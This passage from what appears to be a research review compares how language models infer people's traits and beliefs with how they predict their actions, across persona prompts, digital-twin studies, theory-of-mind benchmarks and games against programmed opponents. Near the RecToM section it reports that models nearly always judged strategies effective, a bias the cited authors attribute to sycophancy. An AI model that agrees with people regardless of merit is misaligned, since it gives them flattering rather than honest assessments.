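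The models matched people more closely when given the profiles. The average error in the probability of taking at each step fell from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The models' relative improvements averaged 25% and 36%, respectively. The best combinations of model and prompt had an error of about 0.1.

However, the result depended heavily on the model. In the zero-end game, only Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini came closer to people than a player who tossed a coin at every step, compared with five of the eight models in the fair-end game. Without a profile, several models took the pot at almost every opportunity, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always took from the third step onwards. Many models kept much of their usual behaviour even with a profile.

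A close match to the group is also weak evidence of understanding. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best fit in the fair-end game, but it almost always answered incorrectly when asked how many points a player would receive after a given sequence of moves. Because Saponara and colleagues combined all the profiles before making the comparison, the match would have been just as good if each profile had belonged to the wrong person.

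The models' choices changed with the SVO score, which is better evidence that they used the profiles. Saponara and colleagues fitted a curve to all the models' choices at the third step of the fair-end game. On that curve, the chance of taking is 70% at a score of 8° and 35% at a score of 37°. At the last step of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing, a higher score made taking more likely. The effect was small, but it suggests that some models considered what a prosocial person would want in that position, because a model that merely associated "prosocial" with passing would have taken less often at higher scores.

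Playing and predicting gave similar results in the Centipede Game, but not always in the SVO test. Without a profile, models tended to divide the points more generously when asked to predict a participant's choices than when asked to choose as a participant. With the options in their usual order, GPT-5.4 changed from self-interested when choosing to prosocial when predicting.

### Profiles of real people

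To test whether a profile helps predict an individual, researchers need both the profile and later choices of the same person. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built profiles from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, abilities and background. GPT-4.1 then answered as each person in 19 new studies of attitudes and decisions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and also surveyed them. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each participant. Both teams compared full profiles with prompts that gave only demographic facts, such as age and sex.

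| What the models predicted | No profile | Demographics only | Full profile | People's own answers two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng: answers in new studies, accuracy | 0.734 | 0.746 | 0.748 | – |
| Peng: the same answers, correlation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – |
| Park: social attitudes, accuracy | – | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Park: personality, correlation | – | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
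| Park: choices in economic games, error (lower is better) | – | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale. Random answers already score 0.629. Predictions from a full profile were hardly more accurate than predictions from demographic facts alone, although they correlated better with the real answers. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with two people who answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Predicting 3 for both is wrong by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but the second prediction puts the two people in the right order.

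Park and colleagues found large gains in predicting attitudes and personality, but none in predicting choices in five games played for real money, among them the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about the same as using any kind of profile. Predictions from the richer profiles distinguished between people slightly less well than those from demographic facts alone, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.56.

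The model may have failed to work out what the profiles implied, or the profiles may have contained little information about these choices. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' choices in the same games. It reached an error of 0.24 with full profiles and 0.25 with demographic facts by giving almost everyone the same answer. The profiles added almost nothing even with training, which favours the second explanation. The weak link between traits and single acts in psychology also favours it. People's choices in the games were consistent, with a correlation of 0.90 between choices made two weeks apart, but their self-descriptions contained little information about what made them consistent. Park and colleagues suggest adding SVO to the profiles, because it measures how people trade their own gains against others'.

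Past choices can be more informative than self-descriptions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, gave three models the survey answers of 522 Korean adults and asked whether each person would go to a concert if they could name their own price. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time when it built on its own answer to the previous question, and 71% of the time when the prompt included the person's real answer.

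Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, derived the profile itself from people's choices. They gave GPT-4.1 descriptions such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and recorded how it played ten roles in economic games. For each of 1,734 people, they then looked for the description that made GPT-4.1 play most like that person. With no description, the median error was 0.288 of the range of possible choices. The best single trait reduced it to 0.132, but this figure understates the error because the same choices were used to select the trait and to test it.

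Jackson and colleagues therefore also left out one game at a time, chose the description from the other games and predicted the missing choice. The error was 1.11 times that of a machine-learning model trained on how other people had played the missing game, compared with 1.43 times when a randomly chosen person's choice was used as the prediction. That second method is a weak baseline, however. If choices were spread evenly over the range, always guessing the middle would have an error three-quarters as large as the random person's, or about 1.07 times that of the trained model. The experiment shows that a model can apply a trait description to a game with different rules, but it is much weaker evidence that this predicts choices better than guessing the typical one.

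### Stereotypes, defaults and circumstances

Models can turn a trait into a stereotype, as in the trust game, but they can also make people seem too alike. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read a person's social-media posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the middle of the scale. The kind of description may explain the difference, since a single word gives the model only the trait, whereas ordinary posts contain faint evidence of it that is easy to miss.

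A model given a long profile can still produce stereotypes of a group. Peng and colleagues found that answers based on the full profile were closer to those based on demographic facts alone (average distance 0.13) than to the real person's answers (0.25). Park and colleagues found the reverse for social attitudes. With both surveys and interviews, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from demographic facts.

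A model keeps its default behaviour when a description has too little effect. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that models describe themselves as unusually agreeable and emotionally stable. Other defaults differ between models. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o was more risk-averse than o1-mini when both simulated real survey respondents choosing between lotteries. In the Centipede Game, defaults ranged from immediate selfishness to full cooperation.

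Instructions can also overcome a model's default. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave small models a questionnaire on financial risk, where higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's answers changed much less, scoring 24.9 with the neutral prompt, 21.5 with the cautious one and 31.4 with the aggressive one. Prompts moved every model's score in the intended direction, but Wang and colleagues concluded that prompts could not set a precise level of risk-taking.

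Even when a trait is well understood, predictions based on it can be wrong if the model neglects the circumstances. In the trust game, both selfish and unselfish people gave more when they expected several rounds with the same partner, and both responded to generosity. When a receiver returned a share 10 points higher, the sender raised the next transfer by about 14 points. The models mostly did not respond in this way, and how much they returned depended far more on the assigned character than on the type of game. This may be partly due to the method, in which each model played both sides and produced up to 30 games in response to one request.

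In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found similar neglect when models predicted the choices of real people. The 42 participants repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with AI agents that acted out different personalities. Participants cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with an agreeable agent and 54.5% with an extraverted one, but eight open models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. The models had seen earlier decisions and conversations but no trait profile, so they had to infer the agent's personality. They also relied too much on what people announced. When participants announced a choice they had not previously made in that game, the models predicted a 69% chance that they would keep to it, but they did so 40% of the time.

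Models sometimes give more weight to the circumstances than to the character. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) cites a finding that the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in models' behaviour than the assigned character did. In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a single prompt mixes up lasting traits with the person's reading of the situation. They had models describe the person's traits, then the person's state of mind in the situation, and then choose. This brought group results closer to those of two sets of classic experiments, but they did not test predictions for individuals.

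### The wargame's risk-seeking opponents

The wargame models scored low in predicting risk-seeking opponents and even lower in predicting risk-averse ones. This is evidence against attributing the low risk-seeking scores to a cautious default, or to a reluctance to attack that comes from a cooperative default.

Exaggerating the traits could have lowered both sets of scores, but only if the options included extreme moves. A model might then choose a suicidal charge for a risk-seeking profile instead of a bold but sensible attack, or no move at all for a cautious one. If the correct answer was the option that best fitted the trait, however, exaggeration would have helped.

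The scores are most consistent with models neglecting the position. A model that simply links risk-seeking with attacking and caution with holding would be wrong about both kinds of opponent whenever attacking a weak unit is safer than holding an exposed hill. Trouble reconstructing the battle from text could cause the same mistakes, so even this explanation does not necessarily imply a weakness in social reasoning.

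Someone with access to the questions could test these explanations by asking each question three times, once with the stated trait, once with the opposite trait and once with no trait. A model that falls back on a default would give the same answer every time. One that exaggerates traits would change its answer when the trait changes, but choose moves too extreme for the position. One that neglects the position would keep choosing attacks for risk-seekers, even where attacking is the safe move.

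## Stories and constructed worlds

Researchers can most easily ask the same question with one trait, then its opposite, then none when they write the scenarios themselves. If the world is small enough, they can ask about every combination of belief, desire and action. The world's rules determine most of the answers, so researchers don't have to judge which move best fits a character, and a newly invented world is unlikely to appear in a model's training data. But the characters have temporary beliefs and desires and barely any traits, so these tests are relevant to the wargame result only if models handle traits in a similar way.

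### Two worlds with almost the same logic

Muchovej and colleagues built two such worlds to test GPT-4o. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, but he has a belief about what each one holds, which may be wrong. He likes both fruits or only one, and he will open one container and take something from it. Nine combinations of beliefs, three sets of tastes and nine combinations of real contents make 243 questions about which container Jason would open. For each question, Muchovej and colleagues recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the answers "box" and "basket".

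The real contents should make no difference, because Jason acts on his beliefs. That leaves 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes. Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing but the fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. This happens in 4 of the 27, so always answering "box" would be right 85% of the time. To test whether GPT-4o was doing more than this, Muchovej and colleagues compared its answers with those of several simple programs. One weighed beliefs, desires and distance as a person would. The others ignored one or more of these, and one of them always chose the box. GPT-4o agreed best with the human-like program.

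MovieWorld has the same structure but is set at a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each lasts two hours, so a visitor who sees the first will miss the start of the second. The films are action, romance or action-romance, and the visitor, who doesn't speak the local language, may be wrong about which is which. Waiting takes the place of walking. An observer with a general understanding of how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions should give matching answers in both worlds. GPT-4o's answers again agreed best with the human-like program, but less closely than in the first world, and its predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48.

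The two worlds are not quite equivalent, however. Jason can take an apple from a box with both fruits and leave the oranges, but a visitor who dislikes romance can't watch only the action half of an action-romance, and might sensibly wait for a pure action film. An observer who allowed for this would predict waiting in 6 of the 27 combinations instead of 4, and this observer's answers in the two worlds would correlate at 0.78 even if they were all correct. A perfect correlation is therefore the wrong standard, though GPT-4o also fell well short of 0.78.

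Muchovej and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to infer beliefs and desires from an action. Its inferences in the two worlds correlated at 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both together. A desire, such as a liking for action films, is the closest thing to a trait in either world, and GPT-4o inferred desires least consistently. Its predictions of actions were more consistent between the worlds than its inferences about desires, but less consistent than its inferences about beliefs, so neither prediction nor inference was more stable overall.

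### Checking a model against itself

Even if a model has a separate theory for each world, its predictions and inferences within one world should fit together. Muchovej and colleagues tested this in two ways. Suppose a visitor believes that the film starting in 5 minutes is an action film and the later one is a romance, and waits for the romance. GPT-4o has to say what the visitor likes.

The stricter test applies Bayes' rule to the model's own predictions. Suppose a model puts the chance of waiting at 90% for someone who likes only romance, 20% for someone who likes both genres and 10% for someone who likes only action. If the three tastes are equally common, waiting makes their probabilities 75%, 17% and 8%. If the model instead puts "likes both" at 60%, its answers may be incoherent, or it may be using a different prior. For example, if 80% of people like both genres, 10% like only romance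 and 10% like only action, the same predictions put "likes both" at 62%.

The more lenient test needs no prior. The tester gives the model back the tastes it inferred, along with the visitor's beliefs, and asks it to predict what the visitor will do. A model that inferred "likes romance, dislikes action" passes if it predicts that the visitor waits. A model that inferred "likes both" fails if it predicts that the visitor takes the earlier film, as someone with those tastes should. Its inference is plausible, since someone who chooses a romance presumably likes romance, but it omits the dislike of action, which is the only reason to wait. Because the test checks only for consistency, a model can also pass with a strange answer, such as inferring a love of action films and then predicting that lovers of action films wait for romances.

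GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions are "unrelated to" its inferences, but the lenient test can't establish this, because a model can miss a perfect score even when its predictions match its inferences most of the time.

A perfect score may not be possible, because the questions covered every combination, including actions that no sensible character would take. If Jason believes that both containers hold only apples and still crosses the room, no fruit preference explains his action. In ContainerWorld, 45 of the 162 questions about desires and 9 of the 54 about beliefs have this problem. Unless the scoring excluded these questions, even a perfectly consistent observer would fail them. The 18 questions that asked for beliefs and desires together are a fairer test, because some combination always explains the action.

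In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May of that year. An early version of their paper, published in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), was titled "Large Language Models Lack Core Features of Theory of Mind". The final title refers only to GPT-4o. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to perform similarly, but no replication on a newer model appears to exist.

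A different test suggests that performance could depend heavily on when a model was released. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had models act on what they and others knew instead of answering questions about a story. Models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks, while more recent ones matched people at modelling what others know. *Evaluating and Modeling Social Intelligence*, an older study, likewise found that people did much better than the GPT models of its time on two constructed tasks that involved reasoning backwards from behaviour. Neither study measured whether a model's predictions agree with its inferences, so they don't show whether newer models share GPT-4o's inconsistency.

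### Three questions about the same story

Other researchers have used short stories, which are less tidy than a room with two containers but closer to ordinary life. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) introduced BigToM, a benchmark of 5,000 questions. GPT-4 filled in 200 templates in which what a person sees shapes what they believe, and beliefs and desires lead to actions. Including some of these parts and leaving out others made it possible to ask about the same events from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

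In one story, Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. For a forward-belief question, the story includes whether Mei saw this, and the model must infer what she now believes. For a forward-action question, the model must predict what she will do from the same information. For a backward-belief question, the story leaves out whether she saw this but adds that she dives down to collect the oyster. The model must infer from her action that she still expects a pearl.

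Each question had two possible answers. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy without an example to follow, in the versions that did not state the character's original belief. The last column counts a story only if GPT-4 answered correctly both when the character knew about the change and when the character did not, so guessing would score 25%.

| Question | Character knows | Character doesn't know | Both right |
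|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Forward action | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Backward belief | 86% | 53% | 40% |

People also found backward belief hardest, scoring 82% when the character knew and 72% when the character didn't. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to genuine uncertainty about whether the character had found out. For example, Mei's dive suggests that she didn't notice the octopus, but she might have dived for another reason.

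GPT-4's 53% partly reflects a lean towards one answer, like the lean towards "long-term" in the wargame. After GPT-4 saw one worked example about a character who didn't know, its backward-belief score rose to 85% for characters who didn't know and fell to 68% for those who did. Its average over the two versions was then about 77%, the same as that of the human participants, who had also seen an example. But it still got both versions of a story right only 53% of the time.

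Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, seem to have found the opposite. Their 1,147 stories have two sentences each, such as: a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once it knows that she paid, whether that was reasonable. All three questions have two options. An updated version of the paper covers 21 models, including these:

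| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The hardest questions in BigToM and the easiest in SimpleToM both ask for a mental state, but they require different kinds of inference. These SimpleToM questions, much like BigToM's forward-belief questions, require a model to reason forwards from the situation. For example, a model can infer that Mary doesn't know about the mould because nobody can see through a Pringles can. Only BigToM's backward-belief questions, which are its hardest, start from an action and ask what explains it, as trait attribution does.

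On comparable questions in both benchmarks, the model was better at inferring beliefs than at predicting actions. When the character didn't know the key fact, GPT-4 inferred the belief from the situation correctly 98% of the time in BigToM and 97% in SimpleToM, and predicted the action correctly 81% and 63% of the time. Inferring a belief from an action, which only BigToM tested, was hardest, which is the reverse of the wargame pattern.

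### What the SimpleToM gap consists of

The near-perfect scores for awareness may overstate the models' ability. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the crucial fact, so a model that always answered "not aware" would score 100%. BigToM avoids this problem by including characters who do know. In SimpleToM, the correct behaviour is likewise always that of someone who doesn't know, and the correct judgement is always "reasonable".

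The low scores are still informative, because a model that guessed would get half the answers right. A score of 15% means that GPT-4o systematically judged actions unreasonable when they were sensible given what the person knew. It seems to have judged Mary by what the reader knows. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. In its chain of thought, it assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box.

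Gu and colleagues then repeated the questions with the model's own answer about awareness included in the prompt. Accuracy on behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8% for GPT-4o and from 67.0% to 96.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less, raising accuracy to 62.8% and 77.2% respectively. GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% on judgement, even with the reminder.

With the reminder, SimpleToM's behaviour question has the same form as the wargame's prediction questions, yet models did well on it and badly in the wargame. Their main trouble in everyday stories was failing to take the character's ignorance into account unprompted, rather than working out what an ignorant person would do. A similar failure can't explain the low wargame scores, because the wargame's questions stated the trait. Predicting what a risk-seeker would do on a map of hexagons also takes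 far more work than predicting whether someone who hasn't noticed any mould will pay for her chips.

### Later results on the same benchmarks

Both sets of scores are out of date, since GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and even GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Later studies of BigToM have mostly found the same order of difficulty, though in models much weaker than the current best. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that small models already answered the forward questions almost perfectly. On backward questions, they scored 57.5% to 86% when the character knew about the change and 40% to 46.5% when the character didn't. In *ABACUS* (2026), a model called Kev scored 74% on forward belief, 70% on forward action and 59% on backward belief. A program that split each question into steps for Kev raised all three scores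 without changing their order.

Models are sometimes more accurate on questions about actions than on questions about beliefs. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) compared four methods of answering BigToM questions with DeepSeek-R1. Three were 10 or 11 points more accurate on beliefs than on actions, and the fourth was 9 points less accurate on beliefs.

SimpleToM's gap also looks less general when researchers make the same comparison on other benchmarks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On SimpleToM, the models scored 21 to 72 points higher on recognising mental states than on predicting or judging behaviour. On OpenToM, which has longer stories with several characters, the gap ranged from −1 to 9 points. On DynToM, where characters' mental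 states change from scene to scene, one model scored 7 points higher on questions about how those states relate and change than on identifying them.

These comparisons have the same weakness as those from the wargame, because the number of options varies. OpenToM questions have three to six options and DynToM questions have seven or eight. One of the models, GPT-oss-20B, scored 13% on DynToM, no better than guessing, so a gap between its scores there would mean nothing. A reminder also doesn't always help. When Saxena and colleagues supplied a table of the characters' mental states on DynToM, the best of the three models still answered only 42% of all questions correctly.

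Larger models have since done much better on DynToM. Wang and Tong (2026), in *Beyond Large Language Models*, gave 1,420 of its questions to Gemini-3.8-Flash, which got 84% right overall but only 44% on questions about why a mental state had changed.

### Recommending a film

None of these benchmarks compares the two directions with the same options and the same chance level. Li, Shi and Deng (2025), in *RecToM*, come close. Their 20,524 questions concern 336 real conversations in which one person recommends films to another, the seeker. For some questions, the model must identify what a speaker intended by a remark, such as giving a recommendation or explaining one. For others, it must predict which of these things the speaker will do next. Both kinds of question have the same options, five for the recommender and four for the seeker. Several can apply at once, and an answer counts as correct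 only if it includes all the right options and no others.

The models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the table averages their scores with and without chain-of-thought.

| Question | Guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender's intention | 3% | 86% | 41% |
| Recommender's next step | 3% | 87% | 21% |
| Seeker's intention | 7% | 83% | 56% |
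| Seeker's next step | 7% | 85% | 31% |

People did equally well on both tasks, while the models' scores roughly halved from the first to the second. The wargame showed the same pattern, but here a difference in the number of options can't be the cause. Nobody told the models what the speakers wanted, though, so in the second task they had to predict from the history.

The human scores are hard to believe as forecasts. People did slightly better when guessing a remark's purpose in advance than when identifying it after reading the remark, even though reading it gave them more information. Real conversations are also seldom predictable enough for a reader to name the exact combination of things a stranger will do next 87% of the time. Perhaps the participants saw more of the conversation than the models did, or perhaps the dialogues were unusually predictable and the small differences are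 noise. Until someone settles this, the models' drop is better evidence than the gap between models and people, because even a perfect observer would show some drop.

Newer models answer the next-step questions much more accurately. In Wang and Tong's test, Gemini-3.8-Flash answered 89.5% of 400 such questions correctly, slightly above the human scores that Li and colleagues reported. Wang and Tong did not include the questions about intentions, so it is unclear whether inference improved as much. If they scored the answers as Li and colleagues did, a 2026 model has closed a gap of more than 50 points, which is a strong reason not to treat the 2025 wargame scores as a lasting limit.

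RecToM also tests whether models can judge if a randomly chosen strategy would be effective. The models averaged about 35% on these yes-or-no questions because they nearly always answered "yes". The rates that Li and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o judged about 96% of the recommender's effective strategies to be effective, and 94% of the ineffective ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Li and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with people. But on SimpleToM, the same model judged most of the sensible actions to be unreasonable, so a general habit of saying "yes" can't explain both results.

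### Finding a rule and applying it

The drop from inference to prediction might not be specific to reasoning about people. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on puzzles without characters. The model had to propose a rule that explained a few examples, which resembles trait attribution, and then apply the rule to new cases, which resembles action prediction.

The MiniSCAN puzzles involve translating made-up words into sequences of colours, so that "dax" might mean red. GPT-4 wrote a grammar for each task from 14 examples. An ordinary computer program using these grammars translated every test item correctly in more than 80% of the tasks, but GPT-4 did so in almost none when it applied the same grammars itself. More elaborate prompting did not close the gap.

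The comparison favours finding rules over applying them, because GPT-4 had help finding them. A program checked several proposed grammars against the examples and returned the mistakes for GPT-4 to correct. With one unchecked attempt, GPT-4's grammars still solved 46% of the tasks, far more than it solved by applying them. Applying a grammar with nested rules is also laborious, and Qiu and colleagues did not test how well people would do it.

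GPT-4 sometimes did better without a rule. In puzzles with small coloured grids, it produced 33% of the correct outputs when it answered directly, but its best rules produced only 19%. In MiniSCAN, its direct answers were right for 62% of the items, but it never got every item in a task right. Individual predictions can evidently be correct without any single rule behind them. Muchovej and colleagues suspected the same of GPT-4o's predictions about Jason.

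These results make a non-social explanation of the wargame gap plausible. A model might interpret "risk-seeking" correctly and still fail to apply it to a battle, just as GPT-4 failed to apply its own grammars. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) similarly attributes failures in stories more to the links between what a person sees, believes and does than to any one of those steps.

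Some apparent failures of theory of mind come from gaps in knowledge about objects. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes research on altered false-belief tasks, such as one in which a character can see into a transparent bag. Many of the models' errors disappeared when the researchers spelled out such physical facts. Gandhi and colleagues likewise note that GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes once the story stated that the character could see through the container.

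Non-social explanations fit the SimpleToM results less well. The models usually answered correctly that Mary couldn't see the mould, and predicting whether she would pay for the can of chips takes no long calculation. They went wrong by not accounting for her ignorance, which is a mistake about a person, although a reminder mostly corrected their predictions of behaviour.

For the wargame, researchers could separate the two explanations by pairing each prediction question with a version that has no person in it. This version would keep the same map and options but replace the risk-seeking commander with an automatic system that always picks the move with the largest possible gain, however unlikely. A model that did badly on both versions would have trouble with the map or with applying rules, while one that did badly only on the commander version would have trouble with what the trait implies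 about a person.

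## Games against programmed opponents

When the opponent is a program rather than a human, the experimenter who wrote it knows its type, its beliefs in each round and the exact probability of its next action. This settles where the correct answers come from, which is unclear in much of the earlier evidence.

A programmed opponent also lets a model play a game itself instead of answering questions about somebody else's. Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Observer, Not Player* that a model's win rate combines the effects of pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck. The most informative of these experiments therefore score the model's forecasts or inferences separately from its game results.

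### Reasoning about the other player's reasoning

Players in a contest can think about what their opponent is thinking, and programs can imitate this to different depths. Suppose a seeker has mostly looked on the left, while the hider has mostly hidden on the right. The simplest hider tracks only where the seeker looks, so it predicts "left" again and hides on the right. A hider that reasons one level deeper assumes the seeker is tracking it in the same way and will look on the right, so it hides on the left.

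A hider that reasons even more deeply may assume that the seeker has thought of this too. Such a seeker believes the hider is tracking its looks to the left and will hide on the right, so it looks on the right. This hider therefore also chooses the left.

Two of the three hiders choose the same place for different reasons. With only two hiding places, at least two of any three hiders who reason at different levels must choose the same one, so a single choice reveals little about how deeply a player reasons. An observer has to watch how the choices change over many rounds.

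### Payoff, forecast and belief in hide-and-seek

Xie, Zhao and Wilson built opponents of this kind for *Beyond Successful Play*. In their game, both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. Each live match lasted 50 rounds. Three opponents, called ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2, reasoned at the three levels just described. Three others followed simpler rules: one chose at random with a bias towards one action, one learned from its rewards, and one repeated an action after a win and switched after a loss.

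Xie and colleagues measured three things separately: the model's points over a match (the payoff), its estimate of the probability that the opponent will choose a given action (the forecast), and its estimate of the probability that the opponent assigns to the model's own action (the belief report). The program stores the true value of both probabilities.

A model can earn a good payoff with poor forecasts, because its choice depends only on whether its forecast is above or below 50%. A seeker who puts the chance of "left" at 51% and one who puts it at 99% both look on the left. A model may not need a forecast at all. Against a hider that stays after a win and moves after a loss, a seeker can alternate between left and right. Each time it finds the hider, the hider moves to the other side, where the seeker looks next. Alternating misses at most once in 50 rounds, for a payoff of at least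 48. In one of the two roles, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, scored exactly 48 against this opponent in all 20 matches.

As seeker, the same model lost an average of 13.0 points per match to ToM2, which means it won 37% of the rounds. As hider, it lost 16.1 points and won 34%. Choosing by coin toss would have averaged 0 points against any opponent. The model did worse because ToM2 exploited a pattern in its choices. Size did not help, since the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B lost fewer points, 4.9 as seeker and 11.1 as hider.

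Training can raise the payoff without teaching a model what its opponent believes. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the best reply to each opponent's moves. Before training, it lost 13.5 points per match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. Both new scores are close to what random choices would produce, so the model may mostly have become harder for this opponent to predict. As hider, it still lost 14.7 points per match to GPT-5.4. When Xie and colleagues questioned a version trained in a slightly different format, its forecasts and belief reports were both less accurate than answering 50% every time.

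Asking a model to reason in steps had mixed effects. In one format, the model named the opponent's strategy, predicted its next action and worked out the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's payoff against ToM2 by 9.0 points per match as hider, but made no clear difference as seeker. Against the opponent that switches after a loss, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider, although an ambiguous instruction to hiders may explain some of the drop as hider. In a related set of matches, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B named a best reply that fitted its own prediction in only 39% of its decisions as seeker.

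### Supplied and inferred beliefs

To find out what limits the forecasts, Xie and colleagues also asked models for a forecast before each round of prerecorded ten-round matches, and varied what other information the models were given. They report mean squared errors, whose square roots give a typical error in percentage points. Always answering 50% gives a typical error of about 24 points on such matches.

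Qwen2.5-7B was first trained to forecast from the history and a description of the opponent's type and settings. On new matches, its error was 11 points with the description and 23 without it. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because even a perfect observer forecasts less well when it must first work out what kind of opponent it faces. The model had also never been trained on prompts without the description.

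More varied training narrowed the gap. Xie and colleagues continued training two versions of the model, one with the description in every example and the other with it in only half. When tested without the description, the first version had an error of 22 points and the second had an error of 18. The second version's error was 9 points with the description, so withholding the description still doubled its error. Forecasts of ToM1 and ToM2 improved, but those of ToM0 got worse.

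GPT-5.4 received no training for the task. When it saw only the history, its forecasts were off by 25 points. When it also had to report the opponent's belief, they were off by 24, a difference well within the noise. The belief reports were off by 16 points, while always answering 50% would have been off by only 11, because the opponents were seldom very sure what the other player would do. A predictor trained on other matches of the same kind had an error of 14 points, so the history contained enough information for better forecasts.

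In one test, Xie and colleagues took 54 decisions from six matches and added a belief to the prompt, which was either GPT-5.4's own earlier estimate, the opponent's true belief, or a belief from a different match. The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff given the opponent's true probabilities.

| Belief in the prompt | Error of the forecast | Agreement with the best action |
|---|---|---|
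| GPT-5.4's own estimate | 21 points | 36 of 54 (66.7%) |
| The opponent's true belief | 12 points | 52 of 54 (96.3%) |

Replacing GPT-5.4's estimate with the true belief raised the expected payoff by 0.19 points per round, while replacing a belief from another match with the true one raised it by 0.30. GPT-5.4's estimates were therefore about 0.11 points per round better than beliefs from other matches, so they contained some information about the opponent, even though they were less accurate than a constant guess.

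### Whether this reverses the wargame result

In hide-and-seek, using supplied information about the opponent was easier than inferring it. This appears to be the opposite of the wargame result.

However, inferring a trait and predicting an action differ in difficulty, and which is harder depends on the game. In hide-and-seek, knowing what the opponent actually believes is almost enough to predict what it will do. A hider that expects the seeker to look on the left will probably hide on the right, and a one-line rule can predict this. In a wargame, knowing that an opponent is risk-seeking helps very little until the observer has worked out which moves are risky on that map.

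Inference is harder in hide-and-seek than in the wargame, where the answer was probably one of two everyday labels. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 had at most nine rounds of play from which to estimate a probability that changed every round, and it knew nothing about the opponent's algorithm. It could do the calculation itself. When Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's exact rules and let it keep its own record of the opponent's state, 52 of its 54 forecasts were within a tenth of a percentage point of the true probability. Without the rules, it had to guess how the opponent learned. There was no human group for comparison, so it is unclear how well people would have guessed.

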